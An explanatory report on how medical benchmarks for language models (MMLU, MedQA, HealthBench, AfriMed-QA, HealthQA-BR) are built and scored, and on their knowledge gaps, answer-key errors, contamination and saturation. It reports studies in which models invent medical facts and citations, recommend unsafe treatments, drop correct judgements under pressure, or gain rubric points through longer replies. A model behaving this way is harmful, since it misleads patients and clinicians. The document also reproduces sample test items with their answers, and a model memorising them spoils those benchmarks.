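# Medical Benchmarks for Language Models: What MMLU, HealthBench, AfriMed-QA and HealthQA-BR Measure and How Their Knowledge Gaps Compare

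## What medical benchmarks are and how they are scored

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks about health with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving every model the same questions and scoring the answers under the same rule. The best-known medical benchmarks consist of questions from American licensing exams. Newer ones include conversations with patients, questions from African medical schools, and Brazil's national exams for doctors, nurses and other health workers.

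*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, meaning the ability people care about. In one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. For a medical exam set, the phenomenon is usually something like "knows enough medicine to be useful", which nobody can observe directly. The usefulness of a score therefore depends on how well the task represents that ability, a property psychologists call construct validity.

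Medicine already has a stricter test of whether something works, the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance and compare outcomes. But trials are so slow that developers often replace a model before a trial of it could finish. Licensing exams offered a quicker option because they already had questions written by specialists and an official answer key. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) examined the test data used in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years. Sixty percent relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA, and the other 40 percent on real hospital data.

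Alaa and colleagues think the field adopted these exams too easily. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) checks the baseline knowledge of people who are about to treat patients, and it has been refined over decades of use with human candidates. Those candidates also have years of experience on the wards and can examine a patient, which the exam doesn't have to test. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that a good result shows the same readiness in a language model.

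### Three formats

A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers. Here is an invented example. A two-year-old has had watery diarrhoea for two days, is irritable, drinks eagerly, and her skin flattens slowly after being pinched. What should she receive first: (A) oral rehydration solution, (B) intravenous fluids, (C) loperamide, an antidiarrhoeal drug, or (D) amoxicillin, an antibiotic? The correct answer is A.

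The score on a set of multiple-choice questions is accuracy, the share that the model answers correctly. Benchmarks differ in how they extract the model's answer. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the general-knowledge test MMLU, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. *HealthQA-BR* (D'addario, 2025), a Brazilian benchmark, instructed each model to return a single letter.

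A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so equal accuracies on tests with different numbers of options are not quite equivalent. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. An accuracy of 60 percent then corresponds to knowing about 47 percent of the answers on a four-option test and 50 percent on a five-option test. The formula is crude, since a model can often rule out an option or two.

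Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because free text is difficult to evaluate and has no standard metric. The format is less realistic, because a real patient's problem doesn't come with four possible answers, one of them correct.

A free-text question has no answer options. The same invented case might become "How should a health worker assess and treat dehydration in a two-year-old with diarrhoea?" A good answer would take a paragraph to cover the signs to check, the amount of rehydration solution, zinc, continued feeding, and the symptoms that should bring the child back. Two good answers may share few words, so exact matching doesn't work. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions from across Africa, used automatic measures such as BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. In medicine, such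 measures can miss an important difference between answers with nearly identical wording, such as "give loperamide" and "do not give loperamide".

Human judges can catch that difference, but they are expensive. Olatunji and colleagues had clinicians rate a sample of answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, omissions and potential harm. Earlier, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, chose not to use the reference answers in existing question sets, partly because librarians or automated tools had supplied many of them. Instead, they had clinicians judge each long answer on twelve criteria, including agreement with scientific consensus and likelihood of harm.

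The third format, a conversation graded by rubric, is meant to keep the realism of free text without needing a doctor to read every reply. A rubric is a list of criteria that a doctor has written for one conversation, each worth a positive or negative number of points. For example, a mother might write that her two-year-old has had diarrhoea since yesterday and the nearest clinic is three hours away. The rubric might give 8 points for advising small, frequent sips of rehydration solution, 7 for naming the danger signs that justify the journey, 5 for asking whether the child can still drink, and minus 8 for recommending loperamide. A second language model, called the model grader, judges whether the reply meets each criterion. The rubric score is the points earned divided by the maximum positive points, here 20.

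A rubric score therefore measures something different from accuracy, and a 60 on one is not equivalent to a 60 on the other. Rubric scores also depend on how a benchmark awards credit and which model does the grading. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, lets an answer make up for missing some criteria by meeting others. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, uses 30 equally weighted criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten, a threshold based on answers written by physicians. The grader can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, while the version in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run tests, uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default.

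### Six benchmarks

*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) gathered 388 candidate medical benchmarks and sorted the ones it kept by whose needs they represent (patients, health professionals or administrators) and by whether they mainly test knowledge, reasoning or the ability to carry out tasks. The six benchmarks below recur throughout research on knowledge gaps. MMLU covers 57 subjects from law to physics, and the table includes only the six that Singhal and colleagues identified as medical: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. MedQA comes from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on the work clinicians use them for. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical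 tasks* describes the benchmark's origins.

| Benchmark | Year | Size | Language | Source of questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2020 | 1,089 test questions | English | Free online practice questions for exams and courses | Accuracy, four options |
| MedQA, US part | 2020 | 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them for testing | English | Real and mock US licensing exams | Accuracy, usually four options |
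| HealthBench | 2025 | 5,000 conversations | Several | Largely model-generated conversations; criteria by 262 physicians | Rubric score, model grader |
| HealthBench Professional | 2026 | 525 conversations | — | Conversations and criteria by doctors | Rubric score, adjusted for length of reply |
| AfriMed-QA | 2024 | 15,275 questions: 4,039 multiple-choice, 1,236 short-answer, 10,000 consumer queries | English | 621 contributors from 16 countries | Accuracy; text similarity and human ratings for open questions |
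| HealthQA-BR | 2025 | 5,632 questions | Portuguese | Brazilian licensing and residency exams | Accuracy, five options |

### Why the right answer depends on the place

Much of medicine is the same everywhere, such as how a drug acts on its receptor, but a good deal of what a doctor has to know is local. The most basic reason is that diseases are more common in some places than others. Suppose a test detects 95 percent of infections and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy people. A positive result is right about 89 percent of the time where 30 percent of the people tested have the infection, but about 2 percent of the time where one in a thousand has it. The same patient with the same result should therefore get different advice in the two places.

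Olatunji and colleagues point out that treatment may also depend on which medicines and diagnostic machines a hospital has. Some communities may have to give vaccines, such as the human papillomavirus vaccine, earlier or later than usual because access is difficult. The researchers also note that cancer patients in Africa typically seek professional care much later than patients in Western countries, which changes what a doctor should do at the first visit.

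Clinical guidelines are official statements of how doctors in a given health system should diagnose and treat a condition. They can differ between countries even though they draw on the same published research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules for osteoporosis. The US guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a fracture-risk calculator that takes about ten variables. Doctors in German-speaking countries use a more detailed tool, with about 50 variables on top of bone density, sex and age. A patient near the treatment threshold could plausibly qualify under one and not the other. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on American medical text may fall back on American conventions.

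Who delivers the care also differs. In Brazil, the public body Ebserh manages federal university hospitals within the Unified Health System (SUS), the country's public health service, and runs a national exam for entry to residency. One version is for doctors. Another is for nurses, pharmacists, physiotherapists, social workers and others, and D'addario took 1,164 questions from it. In Brazil, the answer to a question about a social worker's duties after a patient goes home depends on how the SUS works, so a textbook from another country may not help.

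### Knowledge gaps and language gaps

A knowledge gap is a field, region or profession in which a model scores clearly lower than elsewhere because it lacks the knowledge. When a field has few questions, a lower score may be due to chance. HealthQA-BR has 25 neurosurgery questions, so each one moves accuracy by four points, and a model whose true accuracy is 80 percent could easily score anywhere from 64 to 96 percent. On the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, the same model would usually score within about two points of 80. It is harder to establish that a lack of knowledge caused the lower score, because the questions in one field may be more difficult for people as well as for models.

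A language gap is a drop in score when the same question is asked in another language. MedQA also has Chinese-language parts, from exams in mainland China and Taiwan, but they contain different questions, so a score difference between them and the American part is, on its own, weak evidence of a language gap. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) is one of the larger attempts to compare languages, with 56 models and 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

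Bui and colleagues observe that most multilingual medical benchmarks consist of translated questions with the original answers kept as correct. Keeping the original answer is reasonable for a question about how a drug works but doubtful for one about when to start screening, and they found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question. The language of a question also doesn't identify where it was asked. Bui and colleagues note that a doctor in Spain, a village health worker in Mexico and a patient in Argentina may all ask in Spanish, though the clinical norms and resources around them differ widely. Localisation is an alternative to plain translation that involves rewriting a question, or the criteria for grading a reply, to fit another country's drugs, guidelines and services.

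A model can score lower on one benchmark than on another for several reasons. If it scores ten points lower on the multiple-choice part of AfriMed-QA than on MedQA, a language gap is an unlikely explanation because both are in English, though English varies from country to country. The model may know too little about African disease patterns and treatment. The AfriMed-QA questions may be harder, or differ in format, since they have between two and five options. Or the MedQA score may be too high because its questions have been online for years and may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A low score on HealthQA-BR is even harder to interpret because the test combines Portuguese, Brazilian practice and a wider range of professions. Separating these explanations requires comparisons that change one thing at a time, such as the same question in two languages,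 or the same conversation graded under criteria that doctors have rewritten for another country.

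## English exam questions: MMLU, MedQA and similar sets

To show that a model knows medicine, developers usually report its accuracy on one or more of four public question sets. MMLU's medical subjects, MedQA and MedMCQA come from exams and courses, and PubMedQA comes from research abstracts. In 2022, Singhal and colleagues combined these four with three collections of consumer health questions, and the four have been standard since.

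### MMLU's medical subjects

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand, taking some from material written for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 14,079 of the questions for testing, with at least 100 in each subject. The 1,089 medical test questions divide as follows.

| Subject | Test questions | Topics include |
|---|---|---|
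| Anatomy | 135 | Nervous system, circulation |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | Spot diagnosis, joints, examining the abdomen |
| College biology | 144 | Cell structure, molecular biology, ecology |
| College medicine | 173 | Basic biochemistry, sociology |
| Medical genetics | 100 | Genes and cancer, chromosome disorders |
| Professional medicine | 272 | Diagnosis, drug treatment, prevention |

MMLU's professional medicine section comes from practice questions for the US licensing exam. One question describes a man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several bleeding vessels in his neck, and asks which vessel they damaged. To answer it, a model has to know that the parathyroid glands control calcium, that they sit behind the thyroid, and which artery supplies them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a human candidate at the 95th percentile of the real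 exam scores about 87 percent.

The other subjects are less directly about patient care. Medical genetics has only 100 questions, so chance alone can move a score by several points. The usual six-subject medical score leaves out MMLU's subjects on virology, nutrition, human ageing and human sexuality.

### MedQA and one of its questions

Jin and colleagues scraped MedQA's American questions from three exam-preparation websites. To comply with fair use, they shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question at random, leaving four. Some researchers test on a harder five-option version. Google's Flan-PaLM, for example, scored 67.6 percent with four options and 62.0 percent with five.

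Nearly all the American questions describe a patient. In one that Jin and colleagues reproduce, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancún. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no fever, sores, rash or tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood, protein or casts (tiny cylinders formed in the kidneys), and a culture grows no bacteria. The answer choices for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium.

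The answer is chlamydia. White blood cells in the urine are a sign of inflammation in the urinary tract. The usual cause is a bladder infection, but the bacteria behind most bladder infections would have grown in the culture. Chlamydia multiplies only inside living cells, so a routine culture misses it, and the unprotected sex explains how he caught it. Lupus can inflame the kidneys, but protein or blood would then normally appear in the urine. Syphilis typically starts with a painless sore. Tuberculosis can also produce white cells with a negative culture, though it usually develops over weeks or months. The diabetes and the mother's arthritis are distractions.

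A model therefore has to pick the relevant findings out of a long description, recall several facts about each disease and combine them. Some questions add another step. Jin and colleagues' second example describes a man with progressive weakness. The model must first recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, and then choose the gene mutation associated with its inherited form.

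But the question writer has already done much of a doctor's work by including the trip and the results of the right tests. The options don't include gonorrhoea, which a doctor would consider alongside chlamydia and test for at the same visit. The question also doesn't ask what to prescribe or whether the girlfriend needs treatment.

### MedMCQA and PubMedQA

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 four-option questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The questions average about 13 words, compared with 117 for MedQA's American questions, and more of them ask for a single fact, such as a drug or a dose. The best system in the paper answered 47 percent correctly, while top candidates in the real exams average about 90 percent.

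MedMCQA's questions come from Indian exams, but it is a limited test of whether models know medicine as doctors practise it in India. To remove questions that couldn't be answered from text alone, Pal and colleagues used a list of keywords that included "equation", "graph", "map" and "India". This filter will have deleted questions about Indian disease patterns and national health programmes along with those that needed a map. MedMCQA is still useful for comparing fields, because each question has one of 21 subject labels. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) reported that OpenAI's Codex model scored 65 percent in pathology, 48 percent in anatomy and 33 percent in psychiatry.

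*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads research. Its questions come from articles whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. In the statin study, 16 percent of patients on the drug developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33 percent of the others, so the answer is yes. Two medical students labelled 1,000 of these questions, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The test set contains 500 of the labelled questions.

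In PubMedQA, the student who couldn't see the conclusions matched the final label 78 percent of the time. When Flan-PaLM reached 79.0 percent, Singhal and colleagues suggested that the test might have an inherent ceiling near that level. A "yes" means only that one abstract supports the claim, and later research may have overturned it. Some researchers now use a harder version, included in *SEMA-RAG* (2026), where the model doesn't get the abstract and has to find evidence itself.

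### From 37 percent to 100 percent

The best system Jin and colleagues tried on MedQA in 2020 scored 36.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant paragraphs and passed them to a small language model. The problem was the search. Two doctors judged that the textbooks contained enough to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions, but for 68 of 100 questions, doctors found nothing useful in the paragraphs the search returned, because it matched words in the case description and couldn't first work out the diagnosis.

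Larger models that had learned from medical text in training made the search unnecessary. By late 2022 PubMedGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers, had reached 50.3 percent, and Flan-PaLM then reached 67.6 percent. Singhal and colleagues added more than 7 points to Flan-PaLM's score by having it work through each question 11 times and taking the most common answer. In July 2023 OpenEvidence (2023), an American company that makes a medical search tool for doctors, announced a score above 90 percent on the US licensing exam and gave 86 percent as the earlier score of Google's Med-PaLM 2. The company later announced a perfect score on the exam, but on a different set of questions from MedQA.

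By 2026 high scores were common. *OpenMedEval* tested 172 open models, which anyone can download, and found scores of up to 97 percent on American licensing questions. In a *Nature Medicine* study by researchers at NYU Langone Health, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4 percent on MedQA, missing 13 of 500 sampled questions. The study mainly evaluated two commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which scored 89.6 and 88.4 percent, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Kang and Dulout (2026) then reported in *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA* that their own company's tool had tied with Gemini. In September, OpenEvidence's new model Darwin scored 100 percent, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Darwin is a research preview for partner institutions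 and academics, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, so it isn't the product most doctors use.

MedQA is now close to saturation, the point at which leading models score too high for a test to separate them. With 500 questions, a model that scores 97.4 percent could have a true accuracy of about 96 to 99 percent. Differences between the top few models are therefore mostly noise, and a better model has almost no room to score higher.

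MedQA still separates weaker models. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* reports MedQA scores between 49 and 63 percent for five models small enough to run on modest hardware. The same models scored 11 to 17 percent on MedXpertQA, a harder set that covers 17 specialties and tests expert reasoning. Darwin scored 72.8 percent on MedXpertQA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

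### Wrong answer keys

An accuracy score can be misleading if the answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, using the original source where they could find it. The experts first checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched MMLU's key. Weighting by subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error.

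Virology was by far the worst, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the sample, and other questions were unclear or had two correct answers. The key was wrong for many easy questions, such as one on the definition of a pandemic, so the errors probably arose when the questions were copied from a textbook's website or files. Another faulty question was about sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

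The errors made models appear to know less virology than they did. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57 percent on all the virology questions, ranking 16th, but 93 percent on the questions without errors, tying for first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 60 to 91 percent. Before the audit, anyone comparing subjects would have concluded that these models had a serious knowledge gap in virology, but most of that apparent gap came from errors in the answer key.

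Removing faulty questions cannot explain all of the changes Gema and colleagues report. They found that GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91 to 43 percent after the removal, but removal alone could lower the score that far only if more than 80 percent of the questions were faulty. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the model's willingness to answer questions about sex.

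Virology isn't one of the six medical subjects, and none of the six is among the subjects where Gema and colleagues found errors in more than a tenth of the sample. The usual MMLU medical score is therefore much more reliable than the virology figure suggests. But a few percent of errors matters a lot when models score in the high nineties. If MedQA had errors at MMLU's overall rate, about 83 of its 1,273 test questions would be faulty, and a model answering from sound medical knowledge would disagree with the answer key on many of them. A score of 97 or 100 percent means either that MedQA's key is much cleaner than MMLU's or that models have learned some of the mistakes in MedQA's key.

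### Contamination

If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data (contamination), the model can learn the answer key, including its mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this when they released MMLU. Memorised text is highly predictable to a model, so they measured how predictable each subject's questions were to GPT-3 and compared that with its accuracy. If memorisation had raised its scores, accuracy should have been higher in the more predictable subjects, but the correlation was negative (−0.43 without example questions in the prompt, −0.56 with them). They also noted that most questions came from files or websites that put the answers on a separate page.

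That is reasonable evidence about GPT-3, though comparing whole subjects could miss scattered memorised questions. It offers little reassurance about later models, because MMLU and MedQA have been on public code-sharing sites, with the answers, since 2020, and developers train models on very large collections of web text.

Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. This may be a sign of memorisation, because a model that reasons correctly should disagree with a wrong answer key. However, faulty law questions commonly fail to specify the jurisdiction, and a model that assumes American law will often match the key without having seen it.

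The virology scores suggest that Llama had not memorised the whole answer key. It scored 57 percent overall and 93 percent on the clean questions, which implies that it matched the key on roughly 30 percent of the faulty ones, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that had memorised the key would have matched far more of them. The scores are from 2024 models, though, and the key had been public for less time then than it has now.

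Test questions can also leak through a benchmark's training set, because exams reuse ideas from year to year and a training question may closely resemble a test question. Pal and colleagues tried to prevent this in MedMCQA by using mock tests for training and real exams for testing, and by removing near-identical questions. Jin and colleagues removed exact duplicates from MedQA and then split the questions at random, which offers less protection when developers train a model on the training set.

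Peer reviewers of the NYU study objected that the general models had trained on public test questions and answers. In response, the researchers collected 100 questions that physicians had asked in practice and had physicians judge the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models again did better than the two medical tools, EMARKETER reports. Contamination may have raised their MedQA scores, but it doesn't explain why they ranked higher.

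### Changing the question

Another way to test whether a model understands a case is to change the question and see whether the model responds as a doctor would. Without the Cancún trip and the urine results, the facts of the chlamydia case no longer single out chlamydia, so a model that still chooses it with confidence is relying on the option list, on how common the disease is or on memory. Reordering the options should not change the answer. Adding a painless sore should make syphilis a serious possibility.

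Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) summarises one of the larger tests of this kind, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The researchers tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six benchmarks that combine text with medical images. Models often answered correctly when the images were removed, changed their answers after trivial edits to the prompts, and gave convincing but faulty reasoning. Ratings made with clinicians' help also showed that the benchmarks test quite different abilities, even though developers treat them as interchangeable.

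A model that answers correctly without the image may be relying on memory, but it may also be using the text, since age and symptoms narrow the diagnosis for a doctor as well. Its correct answer is mainly evidence that the question doesn't test image reading. An answer that changes after a trivial edit, however, is evidence against the model, because the edit changes nothing relevant to the patient.

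The study's failure rates may be a poor guide to current systems, because GPT-5 came out in 2025 and developers had released stronger models by the time the journal version appeared. This doesn't affect the finding about the questions, because a question that a 2025 model could answer without its image is no better a test of image reading for a newer model.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) covers a slightly later group of models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. The researchers rewrote patients' stories to add irrelevant detail, emotional language or contradictory information. In 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while the other three models kept theirs. Emotional language cut GPT-5's score on the study's own index by 39 percent, from 6.53 to 3.98, but some of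 the other models did better under such pressure. All four changed their judgement of which patient was more urgent in only about 5 percent of cases. Forty cases is a small sample, but the differences between models indicate that this fragility isn't inevitable in language models, and an exam score doesn't reveal which ones have it.

The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* that replaced the fixed exam with tests that keep changing to find a model's weak points. Top models invented medical facts and citations and recommended unsafe treatments, even when the testers did nothing to provoke these errors. The Munich researchers conclude that fixed tests can no longer establish safety, because models learn to pass any exam once it is public.

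### What a high score leaves untested

A model that scores 97 percent on MedQA can recall a great deal of textbook medicine and apply it to a written case that includes the relevant facts. No system could do that in 2020. Contamination probably doesn't explain a 60-point rise, because general models also did well on physicians' own questions.

A model can do well on exam questions and still give poor advice. When Flan-PaLM held the record on MedQA, Singhal and colleagues had clinicians rate its long answers to 140 consumer health questions. The clinicians judged that 61.9 percent of the answers agreed with scientific consensus and 29.7 percent could lead to harm, compared with 92.9 and 5.7 percent for answers written by other clinicians. The researchers then tuned the model on a handful of example answers, and its figures improved to 92.6 and 5.9 percent. So few examples can have added very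 little medical knowledge, which means the model already had most of what it needed. Its exam score did not show how much worse its advice was than its knowledge.

Exam questions also test only the medicine of the places where they were written. Gema and colleagues noticed that MMLU's virology questions refer to "the Latino population" as if every reader were in the United States. Models score lower on questions from African medical schools than on MedQA, and translating MMLU into other languages does not remove its American assumptions.

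Much of a doctor's work doesn't resemble an exam. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents a list of uses for medical AI, drawn up with clinicians, that includes writing visit notes and explaining conditions to patients, neither of which MedQA covers. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a test of 95 models on 87 tasks, from triage to billing, built from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable at tasks that resemble everyday clinical documentation.

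The model with the highest exam score does not necessarily give the best advice in conversation. In the NYU study, Gemini had the highest MedQA score, but GPT led on open-ended conversations with patients and clinicians, 88.0 to 79.3.

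## Conversations graded against doctors' criteria: HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health by early 2026. Their messages rarely look like exam questions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models reply to such messages. The model reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes the next reply, which a model grader scores by rubric.

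### The conversations and the criteria

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The users in HealthBench's 5,000 conversations include members of the public and health workers.

Language models wrote most of the conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes a pipeline that started from lists physicians wrote and filtered the results for relevance, realism and self-consistency. Zheng and colleagues add that others came from search queries and red-teaming, in which testers look for messages that models handle badly. The mix of topics therefore reflects OpenAI's choices and isn't a sample of what people ask.

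The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes, and Inspect Evals lists the size of each theme.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local care and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handles unclear symptoms or unsettled evidence |
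| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Matches the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices that information is missing and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises an emergency and directs the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Writes or organises clinical records correctly |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, the aspects of a reply that HealthBench tests. Completeness accounts for 39 percent of the criteria, accuracy for 33, context awareness for 16, communication quality for 8 and instruction following for 4. Nearly three-quarters of the criteria therefore concern whether a reply's medical content is correct and complete.

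OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 standard criteria that multiple physicians validated, covering critical behaviours such as sending someone to emergency care. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that models handled badly. The best model scored about 32 on it at launch.

### How a reply earns its score

The grader checks the reply against one criterion at a time, using the conversation as context. The rubric score is again the points earned, including any negative ones, divided by the maximum positive points.

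Suppose a man writes that his father's right arm went weak half an hour ago and his speech is slurred. A doctor might write these four criteria:

- +7: tells him to call emergency services immediately
- +5: tells him to note when the symptoms began, because some stroke treatments work only in the first hours
- +3: uses plain language
- −6: recommends aspirin before a scan has ruled out bleeding in the brain

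A model tells him in plain words to call an ambulance and give his father an aspirin. This meets criteria worth +7, +3 and −6, for a total of 4. The positive points add up to 15, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. Without the aspirin advice, it would have been 10/15, or 0.67.

A single conversation can have a negative score. A reply that recommended aspirin and met no other criterion would get −6/15, or −0.40. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations, then clips the average to between 0 and 1. Developers usually multiply the result by 100.

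Because the points are added together, good content can outweigh a hazard. A reply that met all four criteria above, including the one on aspirin, would score 9/15, or 0.60. A reply that said only "call an ambulance now", in language too technical to earn the +3, would score 7/15, or 0.47, though it is safer. How often this happens depends on how heavily the physicians penalised dangerous advice. In PhysicianBench, which tests models on work with electronic patient records, good content can't make up for a failure, because a case counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, as *InclusionMed* explains.

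### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025. The closest rivals at HealthBench's launch were xAI's Grok 3, at 54, and Google's Gemini 2.5, at 52, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Later in 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 reached 67.2 in OpenAI's own tests. The table combines these results with more recent ones from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. None of the scores in the table are corrected for length.

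| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 31.1 | 95.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 95.4 |

GPT-4o's 0.0 on the Hard subset is probably a result of clipping, since an average of exactly zero would be a coincidence. The scores of OpenAI's models after GPT-5 are more puzzling. They are about ten points lower on HealthBench, although these models are clearly stronger on other tests.

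The likeliest explanation is that their replies are shorter. A long reply has more chances to meet a positive criterion, particularly when 39 percent of the criteria are about completeness. OpenAI acknowledges that a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer without making them any more useful. It therefore now reports a second score, adjusted for length:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

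Length is measured in characters per reply. The rate is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard and 0.20 for Consensus. The low rate for Consensus makes sense, because a long reply has little advantage when the criterion is whether it tells a patient to go to hospital. GPT-6 Astra's replies average 1,760 characters, so the length adjustment raises its HealthBench score from 56.9 to 58.3. At the same rate, about 1,700 extra characters per reply would account for the whole gap between Astra and GPT-5.

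The adjustment also changes which model comes first, since GPT-5.5 beats Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 without it but loses by 56.5 to 58.3 with it. A difference of a few points between two models on HealthBench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long their replies were.

After the adjustment, the five models in OpenAI's comparison all score between 55.8 and 58.3. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between leading models mostly reflect imprecise grading. A rubric benchmark can stop separating models at 58, well below the nearly 100 percent at which MedQA became saturated, because doctors disagree about some criteria and a reply of sensible length won't meet them all.

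Because an average can also hide occasional bad replies, HealthBench tests worst-case performance by looking at the least helpful of a model's replies to the same conversation. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that scores fell by a third on this measure, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Those results are for models from spring 2025. Consensus scores have improved since, but a score of 95 still means replies fall short on about one in twenty of the checks that doctors most agreed on.

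### Where GPT-4.1 lost points

The most detailed breakdown is for GPT-4.1, which scored 47.9 overall. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, reproduce GPT-4.1's English results as a baseline for a Japanese version. The model scored highest on emergency referrals (66.1), followed by expertise-tailored communication (57.5), uncertainty (49.3), response depth (47.3), health data tasks and global health (both 39.8), and context seeking (37.7).

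GPT-4.1's scores were similarly spread across the axes, with 76.2 for communication quality, 63.1 for instruction following and 60.4 for accuracy, but only 39.3 for completeness and 38.1 for context awareness. Its answers were mostly clear and correct, and it lost most of its points by leaving things out or overlooking something about the user's situation.

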